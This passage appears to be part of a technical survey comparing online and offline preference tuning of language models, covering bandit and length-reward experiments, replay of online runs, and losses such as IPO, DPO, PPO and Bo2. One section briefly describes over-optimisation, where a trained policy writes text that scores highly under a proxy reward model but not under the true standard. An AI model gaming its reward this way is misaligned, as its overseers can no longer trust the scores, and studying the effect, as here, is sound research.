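Theory predicts that fresh samples help most when the model produces its best answers only occasionally. This is hard to check with human preferences, because nobody knows the true reward or how often the model's answers come near the reward's peak. In 2024, Tajwar and colleagues avoided this problem by designing their own rewards and choosing where they peaked. They ran offline and online versions of several losses in the same training loop, so they could change the source of the text or the loss and keep everything else the same.

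### A bandit with two reward peaks

The simplest task is a *bandit*, a problem in which the learner gives one response, gets a reward and stops. The prompt is one token from a vocabulary of 100, numbered 0 to 99, and the response is ten tokens. Each token has its own reward, and the reward for the response is their average. The policy is a transformer with 0.9 million parameters, trained directly on the true reward without a reward model.

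The reference policy puts most of its probability on low-numbered tokens, around 15. Tajwar and colleagues then define two rewards for a token $a$:

$$R_1(a)=e^{-((a-70)/10)^2}\qquad R_2(a)=e^{-((a-20)/10)^2}$$

A token earns 1 at a reward's peak and 0.37 ten places away. $R_2$ peaks near the tokens the reference policy usually picks, and $R_1$ peaks far out in its tail. Under the reference policy's formula, token 20 is about eight times as likely as token 70, so a response of ten 20s is about a billion times as likely as a response of ten 70s. Before training, the policy earns about 0.05 or less on $R_1$ and at least 0.24 on $R_2$.

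$R_1$ is easier to optimize than these odds suggest because it averages over tokens. A response with a single token near 70 already gets a reward of about 0.1, more than most of the responses it is compared with, so the policy can improve one token at a time without having to sample ten good tokens at once by chance.

### Three tasks about length

Tajwar and colleagues move up to real language models, but use a true reward that depends only on response length. They create preference pairs using that rule, train a reward model on the pairs, and tune the policy against the reward model. The policy is never trained directly on the true reward, but the researchers can track it throughout.

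- **Min Length** prefers the shorter response. The best response is empty, which the reference policy rarely produces.
- **Mode Length** prefers the response closest to the average length in the dataset, 203, where the reference policy already puts much of its probability.
- **Skew Length** also prefers shorter responses, but the data differ. With 95% probability, the researchers cut a response down to a length drawn from an exponential distribution, and they leave the other 5% as the SFT model would write them. Most of the preference data therefore looks unlike the reference policy's own text.

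Mode Length puts the peak near the reference policy, and the other two tasks put it far away. Skew Length adds a mismatch between the reference policy and the data. No task combines a near peak with mismatched data, so the design does not fully separate the effect of the peak's position from the effect of data coverage.

They make a run more or less on-policy by changing the batch size $B$ or the number of passes $T$. They vary $B$ from 64 to 256 but always use a minibatch of 64 for each update. This keeps the noise in each gradient about the same while the age of the text changes.

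### Fresher samples help when the peak is far away

In the bandit experiments, best-of-N fine-tuning had a fixed total budget of samples. Drawing small batches often from recent policies gave higher rewards, and sooner, than drawing large batches rarely. This held for both rewards, but stale samples did much less harm on $R_2$, where the peak is close. The KL divergence between the policy and the earlier version that generated its training batch rose higher with larger batches, so batch size did control how far the policy moved from the one that generated its data.

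PPO behaved the same way on the length tasks. In Min Length, smaller values of $B$ produced shorter responses, and runs with $B$ at 64 or 128 raised the reward model's score faster than runs at 192 or 256. In Skew Length, the gaps between batch sizes were even wider. RWR and REINFORCE followed the same pattern, apart from some unstable runs. In Mode Length, batch size made almost no difference to any of the methods, and instability was sometimes worst in the runs with the freshest samples.

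The Mode Length result is weaker evidence than it looks. A model that starts near the best policy has little left to gain, so any two methods will perform about equally unless one of them damages the model. We can't tell from this experiment whether fresh samples stop mattering because the model is near the peak or because little improvement remains. For a developer, the two usually occur together.

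### Rejected responses help under the same condition

Tajwar and colleagues tested the loss on its own by fixing the data and comparing methods that only raise likelihoods with methods that also lower some. In the bandit on $R_1$, offline IPO reached a better trade-off between reward and distance from the reference policy than offline best-of-N or offline RWR. On $R_2$, the gap between IPO and RWR, the best supervised method, was smaller.

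IPO differs from best-of-N in more than its downward push, so they also tried best-of-N with an explicit penalty on the losing responses:

$$-\log\pi_\theta(y_{\text{best}}\mid x)+\beta\sum_{y_j\neq y_{\text{best}}}\log\pi_\theta(y_j\mid x)$$

They usually set $\beta$ to 1. The penalty has no lower bound, because a log-probability can fall forever, so they apply it only while a losing response's probability is above a threshold. With this one change, best-of-N did much better on both rewards. They say in one passage that it closes the gap to IPO, but later that it still trails the DPO-style loss, so it probably closes most of the gap.

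This is the cleanest evidence in the study that pushing down matters, but the penalty also changes how much data the model uses. With ten samples, plain best-of-N trains on only one, while the penalised version trains on all ten. RWR doesn't control for this difference, even though it keeps every sample. Its usual temperature in these experiments is 0.1, which gives a response one standard deviation better than another about 22,000 times the weight, so in effect it also trains on only the top few. No supervised method in the comparison learns much from the bad responses. The gain may come from using them at all, and a negative gradient is the obvious way to do that.

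The one exception was a simpler bandit with single-token responses, where best-of-N beat IPO on $R_2$. Tajwar and colleagues suggest that raising likelihoods works well enough when there are so few possible responses.

On the length tasks, they compared DPO with offline RWR and with SFT on the chosen responses from the same pairs. DPO produced much shorter responses in Min Length and Skew Length, and all three methods tied in Mode Length. The position of the peak therefore predicts the benefit of the loss about as well as it predicts the benefit of fresh samples, and the same concern about a ceiling applies.

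They also tracked the probabilities of the responses. SFT on the chosen responses made both the chosen and the rejected ones more likely, so the gap between them stayed close to zero, while DPO opened a gap. In the bandit, IPO with few prompts raised the probability of the chosen responses and lowered that of the rejected ones. With many prompts, both fell, and the freed probability went to responses outside the dataset. Those responses may be good or bad, and nothing in an offline dataset corrects the model if they are bad.

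### Combining the two

Tajwar and colleagues also ran IPO and DPO online, making pairs by ranking several fresh responses per prompt, and compared them with the methods that have only one of the two ingredients. An appendix gives the final scores for three tasks where the peak is far away, with the spread across runs in brackets. The bandit rows use IPO and the length tasks use DPO.

| Method | Fresh samples | Lowers some likelihoods | Bandit, $R_1$ (higher is better) | Min Length (lower is better) | Skew Length (lower is better) |
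|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Offline IPO or DPO | No | Yes | 0.82 (0.04) | 1.0 (0.0) | 11.8 (14.0) |
| Online RWR | Yes | No | 0.88 (0.01) | 65.5 (36.7) | 15.8 (9.3) |
| PPO | Yes | Yes | 0.92 (0.01) | 20.5 (25.4) | 15.8 (11.1) |
| Online IPO or DPO | Yes | Yes | 0.92 (0.01) | 1.0 (0.0) | 0.0 (0.0) |

Online IPO or DPO has the best score in every column, alone or tied, but the reasons differ by task. In the bandit, fresh samples alone beat the downward push alone, and the two together beat either. In Min Length, offline DPO reached the same length as online DPO, so fresh samples only saved time (0.4 hours against 1.3). Online RWR, with fresh samples and no downward push, was still writing responses of length 65.5 after 15.5 hours. In Skew Length, offline DPO converged to 11.8 in 0.12 hours, while online DPO reached zero. The spread of the offline figure is larger than the figure itself, so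 it's hard to rank offline DPO against PPO and RWR there.

Tajwar and colleagues call the two factors complementary, and the Skew Length and bandit columns support that. The table can't show whether the gains add up, because it has no row for an offline supervised method, the baseline needed to compare the gain from both changes with the sum of the separate gains. The paper's abstract also differs between versions. In the longer version, Tajwar and colleagues credit methods that use fresh samples *or* a negative gradient, but in the ICML 2024 conference version they wrote "and". The Min Length column fits "or", but only because of DPO.

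PPO has both ingredients and still loses to online DPO in the length tasks. Their explanation is that pairs give a stronger and less noisy signal from each batch, though they warn that online DPO need not always win. The methods also differ in that PPO and RWR drew one response per prompt in these runs, while online DPO drew several and compared them with each other. Some prompts lead to higher scores whatever the model writes, and comparing responses to the same prompt removes that difference. So part of online DPO's lead could come from this comparison, which PPO could also have used by drawing several responses per prompt and scoring each against the others, as GRPO does.

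### The larger tests

Tajwar and colleagues also ran two tests on ordinary preference data. To test the effect of fresh samples, they used Pythia-1.4B as the reference policy, had it write two responses to each prompt in AlpacaFarm (a benchmark of instructions), and labelled the pairs with a reward model that stood in for people. Lowering $B$ raised the final reward for both online RWR and REINFORCE. To test the effect of the loss, they compared offline DPO with SFT on the chosen responses, using AlpacaFarm and UltraFeedback, a larger dataset of responses by models such as GPT-3.5 and GPT-4. The UltraFeedback run started from Mistral-7B after SFT on GPT-3.5 responses, and a 13-billion-parameter reward model scored its responses. DPO gained more than SFT on both datasets.

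These results appear as curves and bars without stated values, so the size of the effects is unclear. The larger tests also leave out online DPO, which combines the two factors, and don't test fresh samples at all on the 7-billion-parameter model. The claim that the two factors complement each other therefore rests on the bandit and the length tasks.

The larger tests did show the two patterns in the probabilities again. On AlpacaFarm with Pythia-1.4B, DPO lowered the probabilities of both the chosen and the rejected responses. On UltraFeedback with Mistral-7B, it raised the probabilities of the chosen responses and lowered those of the rejected ones. Tajwar and colleagues think this is because UltraFeedback pairs a GPT-4 answer with a GPT-3.5 answer, which are easier to tell apart than two samples from one model, and because the larger model has the capacity to separate them. That's plausible,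 but the two runs differ in model, data and starting checkpoint, so the comparison can't show which of these matters.

### Why best-of-N and PPO respond differently to reuse

Sampling is often the slowest part of online training, so developers want to reuse responses. In Min Length, PPO did about as well with $T=8$ as with $T=1$, using an eighth as many fresh responses per update. Best-of-N did better with $T=2$ than with $T=1$ and worse when $T$ rose much further. In Skew Length, some reuse helped but too much hurt, and PPO became unstable at $T=8$. The bandit results for RWR were erratic. It learned faster with five passes than with two and faster with ten than with seven, which looks more like noise than a trend.

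The three-response example shows how reusing old samples can hurt best-of-N training. After two rounds of fresh sampling, the best response, A, had a probability of 0.185, but its share of the first-round winners was only 0.0975. Further training on those winners would lower A's probability back toward 0.0975 and undo the second round. In general, a loss that only raises likelihoods pulls the policy toward the text it trains on. A second pass over a batch still helps if the first pass hasn't fitted it, but later passes mostly hold the policy in place.

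Methods that subtract a baseline, as REINFORCE and PPO do, have the opposite problem. Suppose an older policy $\mu$ wrote the responses, and each gets a weight equal to its reward minus a constant $b$. The average update is

$$\mathbb{E}_{y\sim\mu}\big[(r(y)-b)\,\nabla_\theta\log\pi_\theta(y)\big]=\mathbb{E}_{y\sim\mu}\big[r(y)\,\nabla_\theta\log\pi_\theta(y)\big]+b\,\nabla_\theta\mathrm{KL}(\mu\,\|\,\pi_\theta)$$

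The last term is zero while the policy equals $\mu$. Once they differ, a positive $b$ makes this term push them further apart, and each step away makes the next one larger. *Reinforcement Learning Can Be Recovered From Its Own Rollouts* (2026) gives this explanation for why reinforcement learning on old responses breaks down. In one of its experiments, a 360-million-parameter model trained on saved responses from an earlier run, and its divergence from the policy that generated them grew by several orders of magnitude as its score on grade-school mathematics collapsed.

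PPO's ratio check limits this drift, and Tajwar and colleagues credit it for PPO's tolerance of reuse. But the check can't fully explain that tolerance, because it was also running when they raised $B$, and stale text still hurt PPO. This is possibly because, with a large $B$, each response is used only once and may already be outside the allowed range by then, so it is wasted. With a large $T$, every response has counted at least once before the check starts to exclude it.

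Later work on larger models also found that this check, known as clipping, matters but isn't enough. *Stabilizing Reinforcement Learning with LLMs* (2025) repeats the $B$ experiment at a much larger scale, keeping the minibatch at 1,024 responses and varying the batch from 2,048 to 8,192. Training collapses early without clipping. In *Stabilizing Off-Policy Training for Long-Horizon LLM Agent* (2025), each batch was used for four updates. Ordinary PPO started well but lost much of its success rate late in training, while more and more tokens hit the clipping limit.

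Estimates of how much staleness a run can tolerate vary widely. In *Turning Off-Policy Tokens On-Policy* (2026), accuracy on Qwen3-8B-Base fell for every algorithm as the number of updates per batch rose from 4 to 16, even though 80% to 95% of the old tokens still passed a test of whether they fit the current policy. *How Off-Policy Can GRPO Be?* (2026) found that runs on mathematics problems could tolerate much more. Over 4,096 updates, a run that drew new responses only once, halfway through, did about as well as one that drew them every 512 updates, and only a run that never drew new ones did worse. The two papers' runs differ in algorithm and data, so it isn't clear that their results conflict. Still, the second result suggests that refreshing at all may matter much more than refreshing often, which the small experiments, with batches of 64 to 256, couldn't have shown.

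### What a made-up reward can show

A known reward lets researchers see whether a method improves what they care about or only the reward model's score. In Min Length, for instance, the runs with fresher samples got higher scores and also produced shorter text, so their gains didn't come only from errors in the reward model.

But length is an unusually easy reward to learn. A reward model can learn to count tokens from a modest number of pairs, and the rule holds for text it has never seen, including the empty responses that earn the highest reward. The labels also never contradict each other. Helpfulness is much harder to judge on unfamiliar text, so these experiments probably overstate the benefit of online methods. Tajwar and colleagues note that they didn't study the quality of the reward model.

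The advice about near and far peaks also depends on knowing where the peak is. In the bandit it's at token 70. For real preferences, they argue that the peak is usually far away, because earlier work found that people's labels favor much longer responses than the reference policy writes. For the near case, they cite a 2024 comparison by Sharma and colleagues, in which one AI model supplied both the responses and the preferences and several methods performed about equally. Both arguments are reasonable after the fact, but a developer with a new dataset can't measure the distance in advance. If the only sign of a far peak is that online training helped, the rule doesn't explain why it helped.

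### When the peak is too far away

The 2025 and 2026 experiments on reuse vary the age of the text, but none of them moves the reward peak while keeping the rest fixed, so the condition has not been tested directly on a large model. The more useful evidence is about the extreme case, where theory suggests that resampling should stop working.

The oldest result is a proof in *Exploratory Preference Optimization* (2024). It considers two responses with rewards of 1 and 0.5, where the reference policy gives the better one with probability $e^{-c/\beta}$ for some constant $c$. As the KL penalty $\beta$ shrinks, this probability becomes tiny, the samples contain only the worse response, and online DPO can return the reference policy round after round. The proof lets the learner choose between only two policies, so it shows that the failure can happen but not how common it is.

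*General Exploratory Bonus for Optimistic Exploration in RLHF* (2025) contains a simulation closer to the small bandit. It has 1,000 possible actions with one parameter each, and the best action is in a region the starting policy rarely samples. A policy trained with DPO on its own samples drew 320,000 actions (64 in each of 5,000 iterations) but never the best one, and it ended up putting its probability on a worse one. Adding a bonus for rarely visited actions fixed this.

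This bandit fails where the one with ten-token responses worked because the ten-token reward gives partial credit. Each token that raises the reward moves the whole policy slightly toward 70, which makes the next such token more likely. With 1,000 separate actions, what the policy learns about one action doesn't carry over to the others. Real tasks lie somewhere between. A slightly more polite answer earns slightly more reward, but a proof is usually right or wrong. The value of fresh samples may therefore depend as much on whether rewards rise gradually toward the peak as on how far away the peak is.

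Even when the best response does appear, its share can shrink before it grows. *A Theory of Policy Optimization in Post-Training* (2026) analyses exact gradient steps, without sampling noise, on a single prompt with two rewarded responses and at least 64 that earn nothing. During one phase, called coverage collapse, the expected reward rises at every step while one rewarded response loses ground to the other. A rising reward curve therefore doesn't prove that the policy's samples are getting better at covering what the best policy would write. This is compatible with the result of Kim, Yun and colleagues that coverage improves from round to round, because they assume large batches and exact minimisation in every round. But it shows how much their result depends on those assumptions.

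If a model can't produce good responses itself, text from another source might help. *InCo-DPO* (2025) sampled five responses per prompt from a Mistral-7B model after SFT and paired the ones with the highest and lowest rewards. Pairs made from the much stronger Qwen2.5-72B-Instruct had far higher rewards, and DPO on them gave a clearly better win rate on the AlpacaEval 2 chat benchmark than DPO on Mistral's own pairs. Zhao and colleagues make a similar point in their survey, describing online preference training as reshaping what the model already produces more than adding to it.

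The far peak thus covers two situations that call for opposite choices of training data. In the small experiments, good responses were rare, but each training step made them more common, and the model's own fresh samples worked better. A weak model may produce almost no good responses, and text from another source can then work better. This may be why Sun, Li and colleagues (2025), in *Is On-Policy Data always the Best Choice*, found that fresh pairs helped Llama-3 and hurt the much weaker Phi-2.

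## The same losses trained on fixed, replayed and fresh samples

Small tasks with invented rewards can't show whether fresh samples matter as much when the preferences come from people. Tang, Guo and colleagues at Google DeepMind tested this on four public preference datasets in *Understanding the performance gap between online and offline alignment algorithms* (2024). They kept the loss the same and changed only the source of the responses. They also trained another model offline on everything an online run had generated, which helps show how much of the online run's success came from the text itself and how much from when in training the policy saw each piece of it.

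### One set of labels, two ways to use it

The four datasets are OpenAI's summarisation data, Anthropic's helpfulness data, Anthropic's harmlessness data, and votes from Chatbot Arena, a site where visitors compare answers from two models. Each contains prompts with two responses and a human verdict on which is better. Tang and colleagues trained an 11-billion-parameter *golden preference model* on these verdicts, then used it to relabel every pair. As in the length tasks, they could then score any new response by the same standard that produced the training labels, but here that standard was learned from human preferences.

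The offline run applies the IPO loss directly to the relabelled pairs. The online run first trains a 770-million-parameter *proxy preference model* on the same pairs. Then, at each step, the policy generates two responses to a prompt, the proxy selects the preferred one, and the IPO update uses the new pair. Both policies have 770 million parameters, start from the same SFT checkpoint and use it as their reference throughout.

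The online run therefore has no extra information about preferences, and its labels are worse. They come from a proxy that agreed with the golden model on about 70% to 90% of the proxy's training pairs, while the offline run uses the golden model's own labels.

In an unusual SFT stage, Tang and colleagues trained the 770-million-parameter policy for three to four passes on the pooled responses from all four datasets, both chosen and rejected. The fixed pairs are therefore close to what the reference policy would generate, and the offline run starts nearly on-policy. Developers who use pairs from other models don't have this advantage, so the gap between offline and online training could be wider for them.

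### Comparing runs at equal KL divergence

Preference tuning improves a model for a while and then makes it worse. The online policy eventually produces text that scores highly under the proxy but not under the golden model, and the offline policy overfits a finite set of pairs. Researchers call this *over-optimisation*. It is a case of Goodhart's law, which holds that a measure stops being a good one when it becomes a target.

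Over-optimisation makes it hard to compare finished models. A run with a higher learning rate moves further in the same number of steps, so one run may be near its peak when the other is already past it. Tang and colleagues therefore borrowed a design from Gao, Schulman and Hilton (2023), who studied over-optimisation of reward models. They plot each checkpoint's win rate against its KL divergence from the SFT policy, so that runs can be compared at equal divergence. The win rate is how often the golden model prefers the checkpoint's answers to 2,048 prompts over those of a fixed and very strong opponent, a policy trained online against the golden model itself.

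They also tried more configurations for the offline method. The online runs used a single configuration, which earlier work had tuned on the summarisation data. The offline runs used three learning rates, three regularisation strengths and two training lengths (4,000 and 20,000 steps), and their results were pooled. Online IPO still had the higher win rate at most levels of KL and the higher peak on all four datasets. Its lead was larger on summarisation and helpfulness than on Chatbot Arena and harmlessness.

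Equal KL doesn't mean equal computation, since the online run also has to train a proxy and generate text. Tang and colleagues chose not to count computation. Their prompts all come from the training split, so the result is about how well the models answer familiar prompts.

### Replaying an online run

Online training may outperform offline training because an evolving policy gives better coverage than a fixed dataset. Tang and colleagues tested this explanation in three steps.

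1. They ran online IPO for 4,000 steps and saved every batch of 32 pairs with the proxy's verdicts, in order. That makes about 128,000 pairs.
2. They trained a second copy of the SFT policy on the saved batches in the original order. Since it had the same starting weights and the same data, it should have made the same updates, and its training statistics stayed within about 0.1% of the online run's for most of training. The match had to be exact. When a system interruption lost one or two batches, the learning curves diverged drastically.
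3. They shuffled the saved pairs and trained further copies offline on the shuffled set, with several learning rates and regularisation strengths.

The shuffled set has exactly the same coverage as the online run, so if coverage explained the online run's lead, policies trained on it should have caught up. Mostly they did little better than policies trained on the original pairs, except on Chatbot Arena, where they came much closer to the online result.

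The two runs differ only in the order of the pairs. In the online run, each pair contains two answers the policy is likely to give at that point in training. In the shuffled run, an almost untrained policy gets pairs from the end of the online run, which it would hardly ever write, and an almost finished policy gets early pairs it is no longer likely to write.

The order of the training pairs can affect the resulting policy, even though the IPO loss over a dataset is the same average in any order, because a run stops before it reaches the minimum. The minimum also isn't unique. IPO, like DPO, doesn't determine the probabilities of responses outside the data, so the order can influence which of the minimising policies a run ends up near.

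The regularisation strength, $\beta=0.1$, may explain how an IPO run on stale pairs goes wrong. It sets the target gap at $1/(2\beta)=5$, so the ratio of the winner's probability to the loser's must grow to $e^5\approx148$ times its value under the SFT policy. (The paper's main text prints the target as $\beta/2$, but the form in its appendix fits the statement that a larger $\beta$ regularises more.) If the loser is an answer the policy would never give anyway, the policy can reach the target by making that answer 148 times rarer, which barely changes what it writes. With fresh samples the loser is an answer the policy does give, so making it rarer changes the policy's output immediately.

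The samples don't have to be perfectly fresh. When Tang and colleagues shuffled the saved pairs slightly, the results stayed on the online curve, but they fell with enough shuffling. *Asynchronous RLHF* (Noukhovitch, Huang and colleagues, 2024) found a similar tolerance when the policy trains on responses from its own earlier versions. Of the methods tested, online DPO was the most robust to these older responses, and larger policies were more robust than smaller ones. With the 8-billion-parameter LLaMA 3.1, generating and training at the same time took about 40% less time than a fully synchronous run and matched its final performance.

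### The same replay with a supervised loss

Tang and colleagues then repeated the comparison with Bo2, whose offline version here is SFT on the chosen responses of the fixed pairs. The Bo2 loss printed in the paper lacks its minus sign, and as printed would train the policy away from the winning responses. The paper reports the results only as plotted points, so the table describes them in words.

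| Loss | Fixed pairs, golden labels | Online run's pairs, shuffled | Fresh samples |
|---|---|---|---|
| IPO | Below the online run on all four datasets | Little better than fixed pairs, except on Chatbot Arena, where it came close to the online run | Best win rate at a given KL, and highest peak |
| Bo2 | Below the online run, except on Chatbot Arena, where it did as well or slightly better | About equal to the online run | Best or level with the best |

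With Bo2, a copy trained on the online run's samples in random order did about as well as the online run, so the online advantage came mostly from the text collected. With IPO, training on the shuffled samples lost most of the advantage, so most of the benefit of fresh samples must have come from their match with the current policy. If the gain from samples depends this much on the loss, it makes little sense to add the two gains together.

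The difference is consistent with how the two losses use old samples. Bo2 only trains the policy toward good answers, while IPO also lowers the probability of losing answers that the policy may never generate.

The three-response example helps interpret the Bo2 match. Suppose online Bo2 runs for five rounds, and we then fit a new policy to all the winners, shuffled together. The best response, A, makes up 10%, 19%, 34%, 56% and 81% of the winners in successive rounds, so the replayed policy gives A the average, 40%. This policy's expected reward is 0.68 at a KL of 0.75 from the reference policy.

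The online run was in nearly the same position after its third round, with a reward of 0.67 at a KL of 0.76, so the replayed policy falls on the online curve when reward is plotted against KL. But the online run went on to a reward of 0.90 at a KL of 2.04, which the replayed policy can't reach because half of its training text is early winners. Tang and colleagues report that the Bo2 curves match over the range of KL that training reached, so a replayed Bo2 policy could be as good as the online one at the same KL and still not get as far.

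### Replay and stale samples on newer models

*Reinforcement Learning Can Be Recovered From Its Own Rollouts* is the closest later test. It replays saved responses from a reinforcement learning run that trained Qwen3-1.7B-Base on mathematics problems. At each step, the replayed policy trains on the responses the online policy wrote at that step. With the original reinforcement learning loss, the replayed policy drifted away from the online run. Correcting for the mismatch between the two policies slowed the drift, but the replayed policy still eventually fell behind. With a maximum-likelihood loss, it tracked the online run.

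This is the same split between losses, in a newer model trained with rewards for correct answers instead of learned preferences. However, Tang and colleagues' IPO copy stayed close to the original run when it saw the data in the original order, whereas the reinforcement learning copy drifted even then. They suspect that the pull toward the SFT policy kept small numerical discrepancies from growing. That would make sense, because IPO's squared error corrects any gap that overshoots the target, while the reinforcement learning loss has a baseline term that enlarges small differences.

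The replay design comes from work on game-playing agents, where Ostrovski, Castro and Dabney (2021) called the poor results of a passive copy the *tandem effect*. *Offline vs. Online Learning in Model-based RL* (2025) found the same effect in agents that learn a model of their environment. Passive agents that received the same stream of data as an active agent, but started from different weights, generally did worse. The data corrects the active agent's mistakes, but the passive agent makes different ones. A language model trained on shuffled text is in a similar position, since most of the pairs correct errors it made earlier or hasn't made yet.

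Tang and colleagues didn't test PPO, explaining that it uses the policy's own samples by design and that it wasn't clear how to run it on fixed data. Later work suggests that the gap would have been at least as large for PPO. *RL-finetuning LLMs from on- and off-policy data with a single algorithm* (2025) finds that an ordinary policy gradient with a KL penalty doesn't lead to the best policy when applied naively to text from another policy.

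Such methods usually correct for old text with importance weights, which divide a response's current probability by its probability when it was written. *Stable Asynchrony* (Huang, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) reports that these weights become so uneven as samples age that a few responses dominate each update. Its method lowers the learning rate when this happens and uses a baseline suited to old samples, which kept training stable with responses up to 128 steps old.

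Other changes to the update also recover much of the accuracy lost by training on old samples. *GAC* (2026) trains on responses from much older versions of the policy, at a staleness setting of 16, where 0 means fully fresh. On Qwen3-8B, its modified update averaged 53.7% accuracy across seven reasoning benchmarks, against 53.8% for GRPO with fresh samples. Earlier methods designed for old samples scored 4 to 5 points lower, and plain GRPO collapsed at a setting of 32. *LLMs Can Learn to Reason Via Off-Policy RL* (2026) reports that a simple off-policy method matches or beats GRPO on competition mathematics and code with fewer samples. The penalty for training on old samples therefore depends partly on the loss, and the 2024 IPO result does not show a fixed penalty.

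But all of these runs refresh their samples regularly, so they are much closer to the slightly shuffled runs than to the fully shuffled ones. *How Off-Policy Can GRPO Be?* includes an ablation in which GRPO trained only on eight saved responses per prompt. Its average accuracy on five mathematics benchmarks was 44.2% after 1,259 updates, compared with 41.9% after 157 larger updates. Old responses were thus still useful after many updates, although refreshing them even once helped in the paper's longer runs.

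### Text from a better policy

Tang and colleagues tested whether the quality of the fixed pairs was the problem. They had the final online policy, after 4,000 steps, generate both responses in every pair, and the golden model chose the winner. They then trained a new copy of the SFT policy offline on these pairs for 20,000 steps with IPO. The new policy ended up only slightly better than the SFT policy and far worse than the policy that had generated its data.

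They think existing theory can't predict this case, since IPO's ideal policy should improve on the policy that supplied the data. The theory's guarantee is weaker than that.

 

IPO's ideal policy maximises its win rate against the data policy minus $\beta$ times its KL divergence from the SFT policy. It can therefore lose to the data policy if the data policy is far from the SFT policy. With $\beta=0.1$ and a data policy at a KL of 3 from the SFT policy, the guaranteed win rate is only 20%. The guarantee also requires the data policy to give every response some chance of appearing, and Tang and colleagues suspect that this is the condition that failed.

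Both responses in these pairs also came from one heavily trained policy, so they probably differed little. IPO learns from the difference within a pair, and the difference between two strong answers doesn't teach a weaker policy to write either one. Pairs from a much stronger model did help in *InCo-DPO*, which used the best and worst of five responses and so had a clearer contrast.

Contrast between the two responses in a pair wasn't enough to make offline IPO work well, though. Tang and colleagues paired responses from the online policy at step 800 with responses from step 4,000, and offline IPO did poorly on these pairs too. It did better when the SFT policy wrote one response and the step-800 policy wrote the other. It did about as well on those pairs as on the original ones, and which set gave better results varied by dataset. The original pairs are hard to beat here partly because the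 SFT stage had trained the policy on both responses in each pair.

The useful pairs were therefore the ones that start close to the policy being trained. *Preference Learning Unlocks LLMs' Psycho-Counseling Skills* (2025) reports a similar result for counselling dialogues. When Llama 3 models were trained with DPO on an existing preference dataset, their win rate rose and then fell, as is usual with over-optimisation. With pairs written by the starting model, the win rate was steadier, and the 3-billion-parameter model did consistently better. The paper calls this online training, but the model wrote its pairs only once, so the comparison shows the benefit of starting on-policy but doesn't measure the benefit of refreshing the pairs during training.

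### Good classifiers and good writers

An IPO-trained policy can also rank any two responses by its implicit reward. Offline training teaches it to rank them correctly, so one might expect it to write better responses as its rankings improve.

The proxy preference models judged preferences more accurately than policies of the same size. Offline policies peaked at about 70% accuracy on the preference data. The proxy was also more accurate than either kind of policy on text from the online run, although its accuracy fell as the online policy moved away from the proxy's training pairs. That decline probably explains part of the over-optimisation in the online runs.

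Among the policies, however, accuracy was barely related to win rate. Online policies ranked just under 50% of the preference pairs correctly, no better than chance, but wrote better responses than offline policies, which ranked 60% to 70% correctly. Even among the offline policies, the more accurate ones didn't win more often. Tang and colleagues' explanation for the online policies' low accuracy is that an online policy never trains on one set of pairs long enough to learn to rank it well, because as soon as it improves on one batch, it writes different text for the next.

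Every method made the chosen responses in the preference dataset less likely during training, and offline IPO lowered their probability the most. It learned to separate chosen from rejected responses by lowering the probability of both, but lowering it more for the rejected ones. As in the bandit with many prompts, the lost probability went to responses outside the dataset, and only an online run would find and correct the bad ones.

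None of the trained policies was close to ideal. If preferences follow a consistent ranking, the best policy under IPO ranks its own samples perfectly. The trained policies, including the online ones, did no better than chance on theirs.

### Larger policies

The main experiments used small models from the T5 family, with training responses of at most 128 tokens. Tang and colleagues also trained policies with 3 billion and 11 billion parameters, using the same proxy. For each size, they divided the 90th percentile of each method's results by the online figure.

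On two of three tasks, the shuffled replay came much closer to the online run with larger policies. The gap between fixed pairs and fresh samples also shrank, but more slowly. Chatbot Arena showed no clear pattern. Larger policies may cope better with training on text out of order, as Noukhovitch and colleagues found for responses from earlier policies. But Tang and colleagues cut the batch size and the number of steps for the larger models to save computation. A policy moves less from its starting point in a shorter run, so its saved text stays closer to on-policy even after shuffling, which may explain some of the narrowing.

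The proxy stayed the same size as the policies grew, which probably limited the online runs. Tang and colleagues expect a larger proxy to widen the online lead again. Their results don't show which source of text suits a particular model, and Sun and colleagues found that the best source varies between models.

### Changing the loss to suit fixed data

If the value of fresh samples depends on the loss, a different loss might make fixed data nearly as good. Liu, Muennighoff and Ethayarajh (2025), in *Humanline*, tested this on Llama3-8B-Instruct with the losses DPO, GRPO and KTO, which trains on single responses labelled good or bad. The fixed and fresh data used the same reward model and nearly the same prompts, and an untuned copy of Llama3-8B-Instruct wrote the fixed responses.

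They changed each loss in two ways: they used the policy from the previous step as the reference model, and they clipped each token's probability ratio to between 0.22 and 4.48. The table gives AlpacaEval 2 win rates in percent, adjusted for the judge's bias toward long answers.

| Loss | Fixed data | Fixed data, changed loss | Fresh samples |
|---|---|---|---|
| DPO | 18.1 | 24.8 | 25.0 |
| KTO | 17.4 | 22.2 | 22.5 |
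| GRPO | 15.5 | 25.2 | 25.1 |

With scores adjusted for length, the changed losses completely closed the gap between training on fixed data and training on fresh samples. Without the length adjustment, the changed loss raised KTO's score on fixed data only from 14.1 to 14.7, against 19.5 with fresh samples, and closed about 60% of the gap for DPO. GRPO on fixed data ran more than six times faster than online GRPO.

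Most of the improvement came from moving the reference model, which affects how to interpret the last column. Their online runs also replaced the reference with the current policy after every 1,024 prompts, whereas the ordinary offline runs kept the original one. So the gap between the first and last columns mixes the effect of fresh samples with that of a weaker constraint to stay close to the starting model. Tang and colleagues kept the SFT policy as the reference in every run and compared at equal KL, so their gap doesn't mix the two effects.

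Liu and colleagues explain their results with prospect theory, a behavioural economics model of how people misjudge probabilities. In their account, fresh samples and PPO's clipping happen to bring training closer to the probabilities people perceive. They assume that findings about bets on money carry over to text, and they didn't measure how people perceive a model's outputs. The experiments therefore support the changes to the loss more than the theory behind them.

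The changed loss also worked well only with suitable text. DPO on fresh samples raised Gemma2-27B-Instruct from 45.9% to 66.5%. The changed loss raised it to 67.5% with fixed pairs from the smaller Gemma2-9B, but only to 56.3% with pairs from Llama3-8B. Liu and colleagues found that the average log-probability the starting model gives to each token of a response, which can be computed before training, predicted which data would work. The quarter of the data with the lowest values gave significantly worse results than the rest.

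## Different losses on the same preference pairs

When Tang and colleagues replayed an online run's text in shuffled order, Bo2 kept the online advantage and IPO lost most of it, so how much a model learns from the same responses can depend heavily on the loss. Researchers can measure the loss's effect more directly by training copies of one model on the same fixed set of preference pairs, each with a different loss. None of the copies trains on fresh samples, so their results can differ only because of the losses or because the researchers tuned some losses better than others.

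### DPO against two simpler uses of the same pairs

Rafailov and colleagues ran two baselines of this kind when they introduced DPO in 2023. One, which they call Preferred-FT, is SFT on the chosen response of each pair. The other, unlikelihood training, also uses the rejected response:

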